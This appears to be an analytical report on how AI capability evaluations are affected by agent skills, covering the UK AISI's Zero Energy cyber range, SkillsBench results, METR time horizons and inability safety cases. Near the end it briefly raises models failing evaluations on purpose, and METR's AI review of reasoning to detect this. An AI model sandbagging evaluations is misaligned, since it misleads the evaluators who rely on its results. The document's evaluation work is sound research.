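*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that the model matters most. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. The institute gave it stronger security than its earlier ranges and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and gives the times and costs.

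| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can make the tools it needs has less use for public skills.

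Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts and was as good as GPT-6 Astra, all eleven successes would go to GPT-6 Astra and all five failures to GPT-5.6 Sol only about once in 4,400 times. But several other things could contribute to a gap like this.

The result depends partly on the budget. GPT-6 Astra took more than 42 hours in at least half of its runs, so with a 24-hour limit it would have solved the range at most five times out of eleven. An older model that works more slowly or stops sooner might need an even larger budget. The harness also matters more over 40 hours than over one, because it has to preserve the agent's notes and plans. A harness developed with newer models may not suit an older one. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, but a model may still hold back because of how its developer trained it. A setup error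 also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. If every model had that access, the error made the range easier but doesn't explain the difference between them.

The model is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and a similarly capable model would have no successes only if its budget or harness were very different.

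*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found much smaller differences on shorter tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. Their scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on evading detection.

Small differences in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly change how often it finishes a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the agent must get each one right the first time. An agent that succeeds at each step 94% of the time will finish about 14% of attacks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will finish about 72%. Real agents can retry, so this example exaggerates the effect. Still, a skill that made each step slightly more reliable could produce the kind of jump in success rate that people usually attribute to a new model.

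### Questions that tests could answer

AISI could test how much of the gap a skill can close. It could collect the tools and general methods that the Astra models developed during their successful runs, remove anything specific to the network, and give them to GPT-5.6 Sol as a skill. Testing Sol on a second range of the same difficulty would guard against leaked answers. If Sol still failed with a generous budget, that would be strong evidence that the model was the constraint. If it succeeded, it had previously failed because it lacked know-how that anyone could copy.

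The published tables give partial answers to three broader questions. One is whether models keep their ranking once they have skills. In the SkillsBench results given earlier, nine of the ten pairs formed by the five models in the OpenHands harness kept their order. In the tenth pair, GLM 5.1 scored 9.4 points below Claude Opus 4.7 without skills and 5.3 points above it with them. If the runs were independent, the 5.3-point lead could easily be luck. The swing of almost 15 points is harder to dismiss, at about 2.4 standard errors, but it is also the most striking of ten comparisons, which makes it more likely to be partly chance.

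This is stable enough for deciding which model to examine first. It is weaker support for the argument that a new model is safe because it scores lower than an older one the developer has already cleared. Compared with Claude Opus 4.7, GLM 5.1 would have passed that test without skills but failed it with them. A developer who uses this argument should give both models the same skills and also let evaluators write skills for each.

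The table compares how much stronger and weaker models gain from the same skills. Lift is in percentage points, and the models in each row are ordered by their scores without skills.

| Tasks and skills | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, skills from the trained curator | 13.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Household tasks, skills from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
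| SkillsBench, its own skills, forced loading | 20.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| SkillsBench, public skills the agent finds | −0.8 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| SkillsBench, its own skills, OpenHands | 4.1 | 25.7 | 15.8 |

The first two rows come from Ouyang and colleagues, the next two from Liu and colleagues, and the last from Li and colleagues. (The last row shows Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.5.)

Gains from skills did not vary with model strength in a consistent way. All three models gained about equally from the trained curator's skills, but the stronger ones gained much more from Gemini's. When models had to find skills themselves, only the strongest one gained. These results suggest that using a difficult skill or a messy registry takes a better model, while a clear skill can help almost any model able to follow it. Some of these results fit Goemans and colleagues' expectation about simple and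 complex additions, but each row has only a few models. A proper test would give at least ten models the same simple and complex skills, in the same harness, on tasks hard enough that even the best model had room to improve.

The third question matters most for a release decision. If skill lift had a stable ceiling for each model, evaluators could measure the model alone and add the ceiling. No published result shows such a ceiling. Two teams ran GPT-5.5 in Codex with SkillsBench's skills and measured lifts of 19.7 and 11.9 points. The scores of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra rose further when researchers improved the skills or the search tool. Several teams could look for a ceiling by each plotting the same model's score against the effort they spent writing skills, as described earlier, and checking whether their curves leveled off at about the same score. Even if they did, the ceiling might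 apply only to the kind of task they tested.

### Comparing models

A comparison between models can stay fairly reliable even when agents can add tools, because evaluators need only the ranking or the approximate gap and can hold everything else fixed. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight and closed models using the same tasks, token limit and number of attempts. On AISI's older range, The Last Ones, the open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder.

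The same conditions may not suit every model equally. AISI noted that it hadn't tuned the open models for the tests and might have slightly underestimated them. Users who wrote skills for an open model could therefore narrow the seven-month gap even without a new model.

Evaluators can limit this problem by trying several harnesses and using each model's best result, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* does in its tests on current, widely used software. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so Irregular concluded that the newer model hadn't crossed a new threshold. Evaluators could account for skills in the same way by also reporting each model's best score over several skill sets.

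### Tracking a trend

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the growth of METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate.

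If skills lengthened every model's horizon by the same factor, a trend measured without skills would still give the right doubling time. But suppose horizons without skills double every four months, and skills multiply this year's best horizon by 1.5 and next year's by 3. Horizons with skills would then double every three months. To find out whether the factor is changing, evaluators need to test a few models from different dates with and without skills.

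A trend also depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a skill raised an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, the tenfold increase would overstate the improvement.

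Fixed conditions can hide progress too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months "given a 2.5M token limit". Someone who can afford more tokens may see faster growth. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, and argues that these harnesses, rather than better models, caused much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025. If so, METR's model trend was accurate for its test conditions but missed part of the improvement users saw.

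### Showing that a model has crossed a threshold

A single successful configuration can establish that a model has crossed a threshold, while a claim that it hasn't must cover every configuration:

- Crossed: c(m, h, S, b) ≥ threshold for at least one choice of h, S and b
- Not crossed: c(m, h, S, b) < threshold for every choice of h, S and b available to the people of concern

In the running example, the agent scored 38% without skills, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 45%. If the threshold were 30%, this model-level result alone would show that the agent had crossed it. Publishing more skills would not change that conclusion, because a user can always leave them out.

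With the actual threshold of 60%, the same result shows very little. The agent is 22 points short, and skills raised GLM 5.1's score on SkillsBench by more than that (25.7 points). An open toolset therefore barely weakens the first kind of claim but removes most of the support for the second.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. This meant only that it lacked a convincing upper limit on Astra's capabilities. But its September rating rested on positive evidence, and AISI said in December that its own results supported this rating for both Astra models.

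A positive result still has to match the threshold. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by exploiting unknown flaws, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is hardened, but it is simulated and had no active defenders, and the models had extra access. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. These are reasons to question how well the tests represent real targets, but they would apply equally if public skills didn't exist.

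### Why upper limits are getting harder to measure

Even without skills, evaluators are having more trouble showing what a model can't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than five times the estimate.

The interval is lopsided because the model had solved nearly every task. Evaluators estimate a time horizon by finding tasks that the model fails about half the time. If few tasks are that hard, the results are consistent with a wide range of higher values.

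METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its November evaluations of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They add in the full title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

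Evaluators should retest these weaknesses with skills before treating them as the missing upper limit. METR's researchers could write down how they design an evaluation and give that to the model. They would then have to grade the model's new designs by hand, since no program can check whether an evaluation is useful.

Long tasks are expensive to repeat even when a program can check them. If each run took as long and cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, testing 300 skills with 12 runs each would take about 153,000 hours of running time and cost $1.5 million. That would not cover any combinations of skills.

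### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. Goemans was the lead author of a 2024 template for such arguments about hacking. An inability argument usually has four steps:

1. Identify the ways in which someone could use the system to cause serious harm.
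2. Choose tasks that represent the hardest parts of each.
3. Test the system under conditions at least as favorable as the attacker could arrange.
4. Show that it fails by a wide enough margin.

An open toolset most obviously affects the third step, because the attacker's conditions may improve the day after the test. It can also undermine the second step, because if somebody publishes a skill for the hardest part of an attack, another part becomes the hardest, and the evaluators may have no tasks that test it. A low average score also gives little reassurance, since one SkillsBench skill took agents from almost never solving a task to solving it most of the time.

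Another weakness is that a model may fail on purpose, which evaluators can partly address. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist. Both steps made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also tried to cover models that OpenAI might build in the near future, a useful precedent for leaving room for later improvements. But evaluators can't learn about a skill that doesn't exist yet by inspecting a model's reasoning.

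The reason a model fails matters more than the failure itself, because a skill can fix some causes more easily than others. As The Decoder notes, AISI's comparison of open and closed models can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking ability or because it loses track of a long, complex attack. If the model lacks a technique, a text file can supply it. If it can't keep to a plan for 40 hours, a skill that tells it to take notes may help a little, but a better harness or a new model would probably help more. A developer who relies on an inability argument should therefore diagnose the failures, try to repair each with a skill, and date the conclusion. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, the diagnosis should include a test with the tools its successors built.
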